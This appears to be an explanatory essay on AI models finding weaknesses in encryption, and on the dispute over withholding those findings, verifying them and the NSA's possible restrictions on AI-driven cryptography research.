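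Outsiders could check both results, though the AES result was harder to check. As the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the key. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but human experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

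On 30 November Anthropic published further results, on the mathematics behind some "post-quantum" ciphers, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers examined the results and judged the new attack impractical. Two days later the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum ciphers because of a separate discovery, which AI companies had disclosed to it privately.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers testing unreleased models at both companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical and said they posed no immediate threat and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

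| Result | What the public got | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK and shortened AES, July | A description of both attacks | Any expert |
| Post-quantum mathematics, November | Papers with computer-checked proofs | Any expert |
| Ciphers now in use, December | Neither the algorithms nor the methods | People the companies or governments have briefed |

There is a good case for withholding the December findings. A programmer could fix Heartbleed by adding a missing check, but a mathematical weakness stays until people replace the cipher, which may be built into millions of devices. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will take longer. If the weakness is serious enough, publication could also help attackers decrypt traffic they recorded years ago, which no upgrade can protect.

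Withholding so much also caused problems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the lack of detail led to increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin's price plunged and that even security experts struggled to work out how bad the threat was. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but everyone else has to trust the companies' assurance that it poses no immediate threat.

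The companies could in principle offer better evidence. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they know a secret without revealing it, and the companies might use one to prove that an attack works. But they would probably have to name the cipher, and attackers would know where to look from the name alone.

Secrecy also protects people only until somebody else finds the same flaw. Suppose five other groups have similar models, and each has a 5% chance of finding that flaw each month. If they work independently, the chance that none has found it after six months is 0.95^30, or about 21%. These figures are invented, but two companies have already found flaws separately. It isn't clear from their statement whether they found the same one.

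Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, wrote about the problem that week in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing flaws in systems people use, and she welcomes closer cooperation between AI companies and security agencies. But she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but most cryptographers make the same argument.

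Research on AI-powered cryptography has slowed anyway. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the NSA's request, Anthropic as early as October. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) says it is unclear whether every company did. He also reports that the government feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

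According to Geo News, the NSA is considering stricter rules that would require AI company staff to have security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and give the agency the first look at any significant finding. Starting in 1981, the agency tried a similar but voluntary system, in which American cryptographers could send it their papers for review before publication. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide who sees such work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research themselves, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

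Under these rules, very few people could use the best tools for finding flaws in encryption. Anyone can study the public ciphers, but only the companies' staff can use the unreleased models. Both companies are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial models so that customers can't use them to develop new attacks. A university cryptographer who wants to find a flaw and warn people about it may therefore get the same refusal as a criminal. One of the Reuters sources said that some cryptographers from outside the US could lose access to their own work if the government classifies it.

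Open-weight models may eventually give this ability to both outsiders and attackers. In AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If the lag is similar for mathematics, an open-weight model could find the same weaknesses before most of the internet has replaced the affected ciphers. It may take longer, because AISI measured the lag from publicly available models, while Anthropic and OpenAI made these discoveries with unreleased ones. VandeHei reports that the companies had been discussing their progress with the government since the summer.
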